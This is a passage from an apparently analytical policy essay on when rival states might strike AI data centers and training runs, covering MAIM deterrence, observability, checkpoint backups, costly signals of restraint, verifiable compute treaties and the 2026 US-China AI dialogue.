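These models then help build their successors. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says that AI coding agents already play a crucial role in AI engineering. It says this is arguably the start of an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, and cites PostTrainBench, which tests whether AI agents can carry out the later stages of training on their own.

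When each model contributes to the next, a strike does more harm by slowing all the later work than by interrupting the current run. Suppose an owner needs four 90-day runs in a row, keeps its checkpoints safe and replaces its lost chips after 180 days. A strike on day 85 of the first run delays the series by 135 days, compared with 15 days for a strike on day 85 of the last run. The rival therefore gains most by attacking at the beginning, when it has the least evidence that the series will lead to anything decisive. The strike model produced a similar dilemma for attacks on chip factories.

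In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for RAND, Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge "from a thousand incremental steps" and to arrive unevenly, with slower gains in fields such as biology, where experiments take time and results depend on chance. If so, no single moment would let one state dominate the rest. *Against racing to AGI* similarly notes that the word "race" implies a clearly defined finish, whereas countries compete over economic growth for centuries without any of them winning.

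Mazarr is probably right that AI will advance in many steps, and the way companies build models in 2026 supports him. His expectation that the steps will take a long time is less well supported. If AI does most of the research, a thousand small improvements could arrive within a year, and a state six months behind would then face a large gap. He accepts that a single profound threshold would change his conclusion. One candidate is the first model that can do AI research entirely without people. The training run that produced it might have been decisive, but its owner would probably discover this after it ended, by using the model.

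If progress were gradual, an attack would still be possible but would come earlier. Katzke and Futerman note that if a leader pulled ahead steadily, the losing states would see the result coming and could intervene long before the end. An attack in the final weeks makes most sense if the last run produces a sudden leap and the rival somehow foresees it.

### Whether a rival could know the date

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the United States and China cannot watch each other's AI programs well enough for MAIM to work. Chips, data centers and total computing power are visible, but progress also comes from new algorithms and model designs and better use of data. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because the company had used much less computing power than its American competitors.

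Arnold writes that American spies might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was about to build superintelligence, when it was only preparing a national cloud service. Or they might miss a powerful new design and do nothing. Each government would also have a reason to spread false information that made its own progress look slower. He adds that the spying could raise tensions, because an agent who can report on a rival's progress can often also steal the work.

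Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic about observation, because they think a superintelligence project would be hard to hide from rivals, who could monitor its energy use, construction, suppliers and researchers. Both views can be right, since a rival may learn from such signs that a large project exists and is going well without knowing which week the run will end.

The owner may not know when the run will finish either. Machines fail, engineers go back to earlier checkpoints, and managers change their minds about when to stop. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg said that one of Meta's Llama 3 models was still improving when the company ended its training to use the chips for other work. A spy who had copied the schedule would have learned only what the managers intended at the time. Outsiders may not learn that a run has finished until long afterwards. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022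 and announced it in March 2023.

A later strike should cause more delay only if it would destroy the checkpoints along with the site. Even then, waiting is risky if the rival doesn't know exactly when the run will end. Suppose the rival knows that the run will end between day 60 and day 120, with every date equally likely. If it strikes on day 60, the average delay is 330 days. If it waits until day 90, there is an even chance that the owner has already finished and copied the model elsewhere, and the average delay falls to about 200 days. A rival seeking the longest average delay would therefore strike before the earliest date the run could end.

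It would also have to pick the right run. Suppose a developer carries out 20 large runs, one of them decisive, and an intelligence agency recognizes the decisive run 90% of the time but also wrongly flags 10% of the others. On average, the agency would flag 0.9 decisive runs and 1.9 ordinary ones, so a flagged run would be decisive only about a third of the time. Few leaders would start a war with a nuclear power on those odds, though a leader who expected to lose everything by waiting might.

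Sarah Kreps, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, sees this uncertainty as the main danger. She worries that states will misjudge each other's capabilities and intentions over a long period before AGI, and suggests that faster and more open progress might be safer because it would give everyone the same information. Miles Brundage, another contributor, thinks speed is itself dangerous because competitors in a hurry neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument fits the evidence about what outsiders can observe better than the idea of a dangerous last few weeks does, because if outsiders cannot tell when a run will end, they have no reason to be most afraid just before it does.

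### The critics of MAIM and the reply

Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI lacks most of the features that made nuclear deterrence work. The victim of a nuclear attack can see the missiles coming and knows who fired them, whereas progress in AI consists of many small advances, none of which obviously calls for a response. Governments also regard training a model as normal and bombing a data center as outrageous, so a threat to bomb one may look like a bluff. Even a successful strike might achieve little if the owner could continue the training run elsewhere. The owner can also threaten retaliation. In 2018 the United States said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

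In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) similarly doubt that the threat of sabotage would stop a determined state, because a state loses about as much by giving up an AI project as by having a rival destroy it. If sabotage works 60% of the time, a state that keeps going still has a 40% chance of success, which it would give up by stopping. The threat can deter such a state only if its losses from the attack would exceed the value of the project.

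Mazarr restates their other objections in his later essay. Short of nuclear war, he writes, neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory. The threat of attack might also speed up the race, because a state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could probably block the attack. He thinks MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. The superpowers were fairly safe because neither could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on constant readiness to strike first. The RAND researchers feared it would produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

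Hendrycks and Khoja replied in September 2025 that MAIM does have a red line, an intelligence recursion. They say that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act. They add that a threat can work without a precise line. For example, nobody knows exactly which cyberattacks on the American power grid would bring a nuclear response, and no state has tested the threshold.

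They also reject the comparison with nuclear retaliation. MAIM is meant to disable a project before it succeeds, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear program, so it doesn't depend on anyone surviving a first strike. It also doesn't depend on the owner identifying the saboteur. They call such sabotage preemption, though it is preventive in the sense used here. They say instability comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. Even a state that ignored the threat might choose a less alarming way to develop AI.

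Hendrycks and Khoja are right that deterrence often works with vague red lines, but the power grid example involves a threat to retaliate for an attack, which any government would recognize as hostile. A threat to retaliate for research is harder to make believable, especially if the project's owner sincerely considers the research peaceful. They are also right that the race would be tense without MAIM, but governments could make it more tense by planning and rehearsing attacks on each other's data centers.

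Their reply also weakens the case that the last few weeks of a run are dangerous. If a recursion takes months or years, a rival can begin with warnings and minor sabotage, and has no particular reason to wait for the end of one run. A recursion that takes only days weakens the case too, because the rival would have almost no time to notice it, agree on a response and attack. A training-run window therefore exists only if the rival can observe the process in time to act and fears a sudden change when it finishes.

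### The window of the state that is ahead

A successful run may also open a window for the state that carried it out, lasting until its rivals catch up. If that state has the only AGI and expects to lose its monopoly within a year, it might attack other countries' AI programs first. In terms of preventive war theory, the leader is the declining state because its lead is about to shrink.

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash (May 2025), developed a framework for comparing these dangers. In the newsletter *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2025) quotes the framework's four variables from the later report. The first is the nature of the expected shift in power, including how fast it will happen and how long it will last. The others are how well a preventive attack would work, what it would cost,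 and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. "Conflict" here includes both war and extreme demands the rival might make once it was stronger.

Burdette and Demelash apply the framework to three scenarios for preventive military action. The later report, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, finds that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The risk is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also think the change will be rapid and the first state to develop AGI will keep its lead.

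Based on these variables, the leader might be more dangerous than the follower. The follower has to act on a forecast of what the leader's model will do, while the leader can test the model and knows when its run has succeeded. The leader may also be able to use the model to find targets or carry out cyberattacks, which would make an attack more effective and perhaps cheaper.

The two-period model supports the same conclusion, because in that model a state attacks only if it is more likely than not to win now. A follower whose chance of winning a war is about to drop from 0.5 to 0.2 prefers peace, whatever the cost of war. Now suppose the leader's chance is 0.9 after its successful run but will fall to 0.5 when the follower catches up, and war would cost it 0.3. The leader attacks, because war is worth 1.5 to it and the best available peace only 1.2. With a longer future, even a weak follower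 can prefer war, so the result shows only that the leader has the stronger motive when the numbers are like these.

The history of nuclear weapons gives the finding some support. The strikes on Osirak, al-Kibar and Iran's enrichment plants all came from states that had nuclear weapons, or almost certainly did, against states that had none. Israel was protecting its monopoly in the Middle East. The Allies did attack a heavy water plant in occupied Norway to prevent a German monopoly, but they were already at war with Germany. The most important counterexample is the United States, which had a worldwide monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and let it end.

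Several things could also keep an AI leader from attacking. If its lead were growing, its window to attack would not be closing, and it could wait. It might slow its rivals more easily by denying them chips, as the United States already does to China. A nuclear-armed rival could still retaliate, if Fearon is right that AGI would not overcome nuclear deterrence. A rival could also end the monopoly quickly by stealing the weights. In 2025, Wildeford and Delaney thought China could very probably do this. Attacking data centers would not undo the theft, though it could limit how many copies the thief could run.

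The leading country's government might not know whether its advantage would last. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants considered what would happen if China reached AGI before any American company. They wanted the American government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI gave its first owner a durable advantage. Officials in the leading country would need the same assessment before they could decide whether they had a window.

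Katzke and Futerman stress the opposite danger, an attack by the state that is behind. They start from two assumptions held by people who want the United States to race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states understand this and act to survive. They argue that, on those assumptions, a rival might judge that a limited attack could destroy enough American AI infrastructure without provoking full nuclear retaliation. The United States could avoid this risk only if its rivals did not grasp what superintelligence meant, if it could mislead them about its progress, or if they thought they had a good chance of winning. The third condition would require a dangerously close race, with no time for safety.

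In one reported series of war games, the states that were behind regularly attacked the leader. The games help show how players reason once they believe that transformative AI is near. They are weak evidence of how often governments would attack, because the players are given that belief and do not face the consequences of a real war.

Katzke and Futerman differ from Burdette and Demelash largely because they ask different questions. Katzke and Futerman ask what rational states would do if superintelligence were decisive and everyone knew it. Burdette and Demelash also treat it as uncertain whether states would believe this, which is one reason they find war less likely. Clark thinks the risk depends largely on whether leaders become convinced of AGI's power. This gives their advisers an awkward choice, because a leader who understands powerful AI better may also be more willing to attack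 over it.

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, take a view closer to Burdette and Demelash's. They argue that policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might also fail to eliminate a rival's program, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over activity that looks harmless. The first reason may be weakening. They quote President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests he doesn't regard AI as science fiction, though he may have been thinking more of markets and prestige than of military domination.

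They make an important exception. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think a government might do so again if it would otherwise have to accept a rival's decisive advantage, especially if the rival's leading AIs were evidently going through an intelligence explosion. A race would also add to the tension over Taiwan, where a crisis could turn into war for other reasons. In either case, a run of rapid advances or a crisis abroad would probably alarm the government, which might not know whether its rival's current training run had three weeks or three months left.

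## Ways to make these periods less dangerous

A rival that sees a window closing has more reason to attack if a strike would achieve a lot with little harm to itself, or if it fears what will happen after the window closes. The owner of the compute can try to change each of these conditions or shorten the window. Shortening the window and making a strike less useful are mainly engineering problems, but the owner can calm a rival's fears only if the rival believes what it is told.

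### Shortening the exposed period

The construction window closes when protected compute reaches the minimum the program needs, so the order of construction matters as well as the pace. Suppose an owner plans 3 gigawatts above ground and 2 underground, and its program needs at least 2. It builds one gigawatt at a time, which takes a year above ground and two years underground. It would reach the protected minimum after four years if it built underground first, but after seven if it built above ground first, as the Emirates are doing.

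The drawback of starting with bunkers is slow growth, since after three years the owner has 1 gigawatt in service instead of 3. Few companies in a race would accept that, so a government that wants the safer order would probably have to pay for it or require it. The plan fails if the minimum grows faster than the owner can build bunkers. It also brings forward the rival's deadline for attacking, though opening the protected halls in small steps would avoid a single day that looks like the last chance to attack.

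Air defenses can cover a site within weeks and help in both windows. They work best if they are in place before the owner announces a bunker, because the rival will learn from the announcement that time is short. Similarly, if the owner sent extra batteries to a campus for the last weeks of a training run, the rival would learn that the run was about to end, so it is safer to keep the defenses there all the time. A large attack can still overwhelm them. If a defense has an independent 90% chance of stopping each drone, it has a 35% chance of stopping all ten in a group. Against fifty drones the chance is about 0.5%, and on average five get through.

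### Making a strike achieve less

Storing copies of checkpoints in another region is the cheapest way to protect a training run. In the 90-day example, weekly copies cut the delay caused by a strike on day 85 from almost a year to about six weeks at most. A government could require developers to keep such copies for every run above a certain size and to prove that they can resume from them. The owner should also announce that the copies exist, without saying where they are, because they can discourage an attack only if the rival knows about them.

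Every copy gives spies another place to steal the model. If each storage site has a 5% chance of having its file stolen in a given year, the chance of a theft from at least one of three independent sites is 14%. Encryption makes a stolen file useless without the key, but a copy of the key must be kept away from the main site, or a strike there would make the backups useless too. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes sites for running finished models that use strict partitions and one-way data links to keep foreign states from stealing them, and describes the technology as ready. A backup store should be easier to secure than these sites because nobody has to use the file from day to day.

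Copies do little in the construction window, when the chips are the main thing at risk. Spare capacity helps in both. If a share q of the owner's computing power survives a strike, R days of remaining work take R/q days, so the delay is

R × (1/q − 1)

With 45 days of work left, the delay is 135 days if a quarter of the capacity survives, 45 days if half does, and 15 days if three-quarters does. The owner can use the spare chips to serve customers until they are needed. The spares don't help if they are on the same campus or too scattered to train one model, and repeated attacks may destroy them as well.

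### Raising the cost of an attack

In the two-period model, only a very large increase in the losses from war makes peace more attractive, and nuclear powers already threaten each other with losses on that scale. An owner of compute probably has more to gain by deterring sabotage that the attacker hopes to deny. If a saboteur would lose 10 from retaliation and the owner has a one-in-five chance of identifying him, the saboteur's expected loss is 2. Raising that chance to four in five raises the expected loss to 8.

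Mazarr wants the United States to get better at attributing attacks and to be able to retaliate "across a wide range of tools". A threat of limited retaliation for limited sabotage is easier to believe than a threat of war. These abilities could help in either window, but they are unlikely to stop an attacker already at war, as Iran was when it fired on the Emirates.

### Showing that a lead would not be used to overpower others

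The rival's fear is the hardest thing to change because of the commitment problem. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) look for ways the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, even if it easily could. They doubt that AI will make such "trampling" (their term) possible, but think fear of it could still lead a rival to attack.

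They see two special difficulties. A penalty that matters to a state today may look trivial once AI has made that state far richer and stronger. A government's aims can also change, through an election or because new power tempts it. In their model, a rival that is sure of America's present good intentions still attacks if the chance that they will change exceeds c/V, where c is the rival's loss from a war now and V is its loss from being overpowered later. If it would lose 10 in a war and 100 by being overpowered, it attacks when that chance is more than 10%.

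Patell and Guest compare four kinds of costly signal, meaning actions that persuade because they are expensive.

| Signal | When the state pays | Example | Effect on a state that secretly wants to dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | Public promise | Restrains it only if the penalty exceeds the gain from domination |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilizing troops | None, because it would pay to avoid a war |
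| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Upkeep of a foreign base | None, for the same reason |
| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund for good behavior | Assets held by a third party | Restrains it only if the deposit exceeds the gain from domination |

Sunk costs can show that a state is willing to fight, but they are poor evidence of restraint. An aggressive state has even more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding an early attack, so it will pay at least as much to look harmless.

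For the near future, Patell and Guest suggest combining several weak measures. Diplomats could repeat the assurances regularly. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. Congress could tighten its control over the use of force, though the wording would matter. A 2014 bill, for example, might not cover a quick attack by AI weapons, because it applied to combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. Some measures could increase the fear. New oversight rules for secret AI-derived weapons, for instance, might suggest that such weapons were close.

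A stronger approach would make trampling impossible, for instance by using AI systems that refuse to help with it. Developers can't yet make models refuse reliably. The rival would also have to be confident that no unrestricted model existed in a secret data center. Each model would have to refuse to help build a successor without the same limits, and that refusal could make it harder for people to correct a model that had gone wrong.

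Patell and Guest's most relevant speculative idea is to place American chips in a country over which the United States has little control. American companies could use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. Patell and Guest warn that nobody knows how many chips should be placed there, and that a state with powerful AI might take them back by force. The idea also conflicts with making compute survivable, because it reassures the rival by leaving some American computing power exposed.

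Patell and Guest conclude that a believable commitment to restraint would be very difficult to make if a rival were certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it. They are more hopeful about a rival that is unsure of either, or that expects to catch up, because even partial reassurance might keep it from attacking. An uncertain rival is also more realistic. But the restraint they describe would protect only a country's survival, and a declining state can also have reason to fight over lost trade, territory or influence.

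Restraint is most useful in the training-run window, when the rival mainly fears what the owner will do with the model. It helps in the construction window only if the rival fears the AI that the protected site will run. For example, a promise not to dominate others would not have addressed Iran's complaint about Amazon's work for the American military.

### Preparing to withstand an attack

Two strategies from RAND researchers combine several of these measures. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy, inspired by developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry, aims to avoid disaster on the way to AGI rather than to win the race or slow it down.

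The resilience would make an attack on American compute less useful in both windows. The defenses against AI-enabled weapons would make the United States less likely to attack China to stop it from catching up, because the United States would have less to fear from a Chinese AGI. However, resilience takes years to build, so the strategy has its own window of vulnerability during construction. The defenses could also fail against weapons that nobody has thought of yet.

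Mazarr calls his alternative to MAIM "Resilient Equilibrium". Under it, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs, and would also cooperate against shared dangers such as AI-assisted biological weapons. The United States would improve its intelligence on foreign AI and keep investing to avoid falling far behind. The most important part is resilience, both of society as a whole and of the AI industry, which would be dispersed, hardened and actively defended.

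He admits there is too little trust for the promises alone to be enough. Parts of the plan also work against each other. He wants the United States to know as much as possible about Chinese AI while hiding parts of its own, but if both countries did this, each would find it harder to check that the other was behind or keeping its word. The plan suits the construction window better than the training-run window because it depends on his expectation that AI will advance gradually. The last weeks of a training run are dangerous mainly if that expectation is wrong.

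### Agreements that each side could check

An agreement could limit how fast either side's AI program grows, or let both sides protect their compute at a matching rate so that neither becomes safe from attack long before the other. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the incentives as a series of games between the United States and China. Cooperation produces the most economic growth, but in a single round each side does better by sabotaging the other, regardless of what its rival does. Repeated play makes the rivalry worse in these models, although it often makes cooperation easier in other games. Shared risks, such as losing control of AI, could make cooperation possible.

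A limit on the pace of AI development would help in both windows, provided that inspectors could discover a violation before the violator benefited from it. The agreement would protect nobody if a secret training run took four months and inspectors needed six to find it. Inspectors would have to track chips throughout both countries, and a fixed limit on chips would restrict development less each year as algorithms improved.

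Matched survivability would mainly help in the construction window, but the two sides would have to agree whether to match the share of compute they protect or the amount. Suppose one state has 10 gigawatts of compute, the other has 2, and a decisive program needs 3. If each protects half, the larger state has 5 protected gigawatts, enough for the program, and the smaller has only 1. If each protects the same amount, up to 2 gigawatts, neither has enough. The smaller state therefore has reason to reject matching by share, and the larger state has reason to reject matching by amount.

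The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with mobile missiles. A missile that can hide is more likely to survive an attack, but it is harder to count under a treaty. The SALT II negotiators put off the question in 1979 with a protocol that barred both countries from deploying mobile intercontinental missiles until the end of 1981. Carter wanted the shelters for the MX missile to set a precedent for counting mobile missiles. The shelter roofs would have had removable panels, so that the Soviets could check by satellite that only one of the 23 shelters in each group held a missile. Crews could then have moved the missile to hide it again.

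The Soviet Union deployed mobile missiles in 1985, while the United States was still developing its own. The United States proposed a ban that year but dropped the idea in 1989. The START treaty of 1991 allowed the missiles and let each side count the other's without learning where to aim in a war. Each missile had a unique identifier, and American inspectors monitored the gates of the Soviet factory at Votkinsk that made them. Launchers that traveled by road were based at small sites, with no more than ten at each. Up to seven times a year, either side could ask the other to open the garage roofs so that its satellites could see the launchers. In a crisis, the launchers could still scatter over a much larger area.

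A treaty on compute could copy the factory-gate monitoring used for missiles, because a handful of plants make most of the advanced chips. Counting the chips at a protected site might do less harm than revealing a missile's location, since a deep bunker relies more on rock than on secrecy. But companies already use millions of chips that no inspector has marked, and chips are far easier to smuggle than missiles. Counting chips also doesn't measure the quality of the algorithms. A treaty might also come too late, since twelve years passed between the SALT II protocol and START, and most bunkers would take less time to build.

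### The American-Chinese dialogue

The United States and China are not negotiating limits of this kind, but they have begun to discuss AI incidents. Fudan University reports that their governments held a first round of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must control the decision to fire nuclear weapons, but little further cooperation followed until 2026, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*.

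After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, both governments announced a communication channel for incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese statement in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) still called it AI.

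On November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that a week after Bessent's speech, officials still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

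When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month, Trump opposed global AI rules and Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That agreement would do little to make either window less dangerous, because human leaders have ordered every preventive strike so far. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect new American restrictions on AI chips to test the improved relations.

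The channel is most likely to help during a training run, when a fire or a software failure at a data center could look like sabotage. A quick message might keep the owner from retaliating for an accident. It could not prove that a run was harmless, since an owner about to gain a decisive lead would send the same reassurance. The channel would also do little in the construction window, because building a bunker is not an incident that a message could explain. Officials may well distrust a channel they have never used, and Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis.

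### The case for leaving compute exposed

Survivable compute would protect a dangerous AI program as well as a harmless one. If a state were about to lose control of a superintelligence, or to use one to dominate everyone else, other countries might need a way to stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on sabotage being possible, because the threat of it would not deter a state whose data centers could survive it. On this view, the vulnerability of data centers is useful because it restrains their owners.

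Mazarr's Cold War argument is that both sides are safer when neither can gain by striking first. It applies only partly to AI compute because, unlike a surviving missile, a training site that survives an attack might go on to produce the advantage its rival fears.

A better reply is that exposure to attack is a poor check on dangerous AI. The strike model suggests that attacks on compute would delay an AI program by a few years at most, and the owner would probably become more secretive and less careful. Nuclear weapons would protect the most powerful AI programs from attack even if their buildings were flimsy. Exposure is a greater danger to countries like the Emirates, whose neighbors may attack for reasons unrelated to AI safety. An owner that realizes it is losing control of a model can also cut off the power to its own bunker. A foreign attack would be useful mainly if the owner failed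 to see the danger or refused to act, and the attacker would have to recognize this from outside.

A compromise would be to protect the computers that run existing models for essential services and leave the largest training sites exposed. RAND recommends secure data centers for two such services, national security and emergency response. But chips that run models can also train them, so the number of protected chips would have to stay below the minimum needed for a dangerous training run. As algorithms improved, that minimum would fall, and the owner would have to move some chips out of the protected sites or accept inspections of how it used them.
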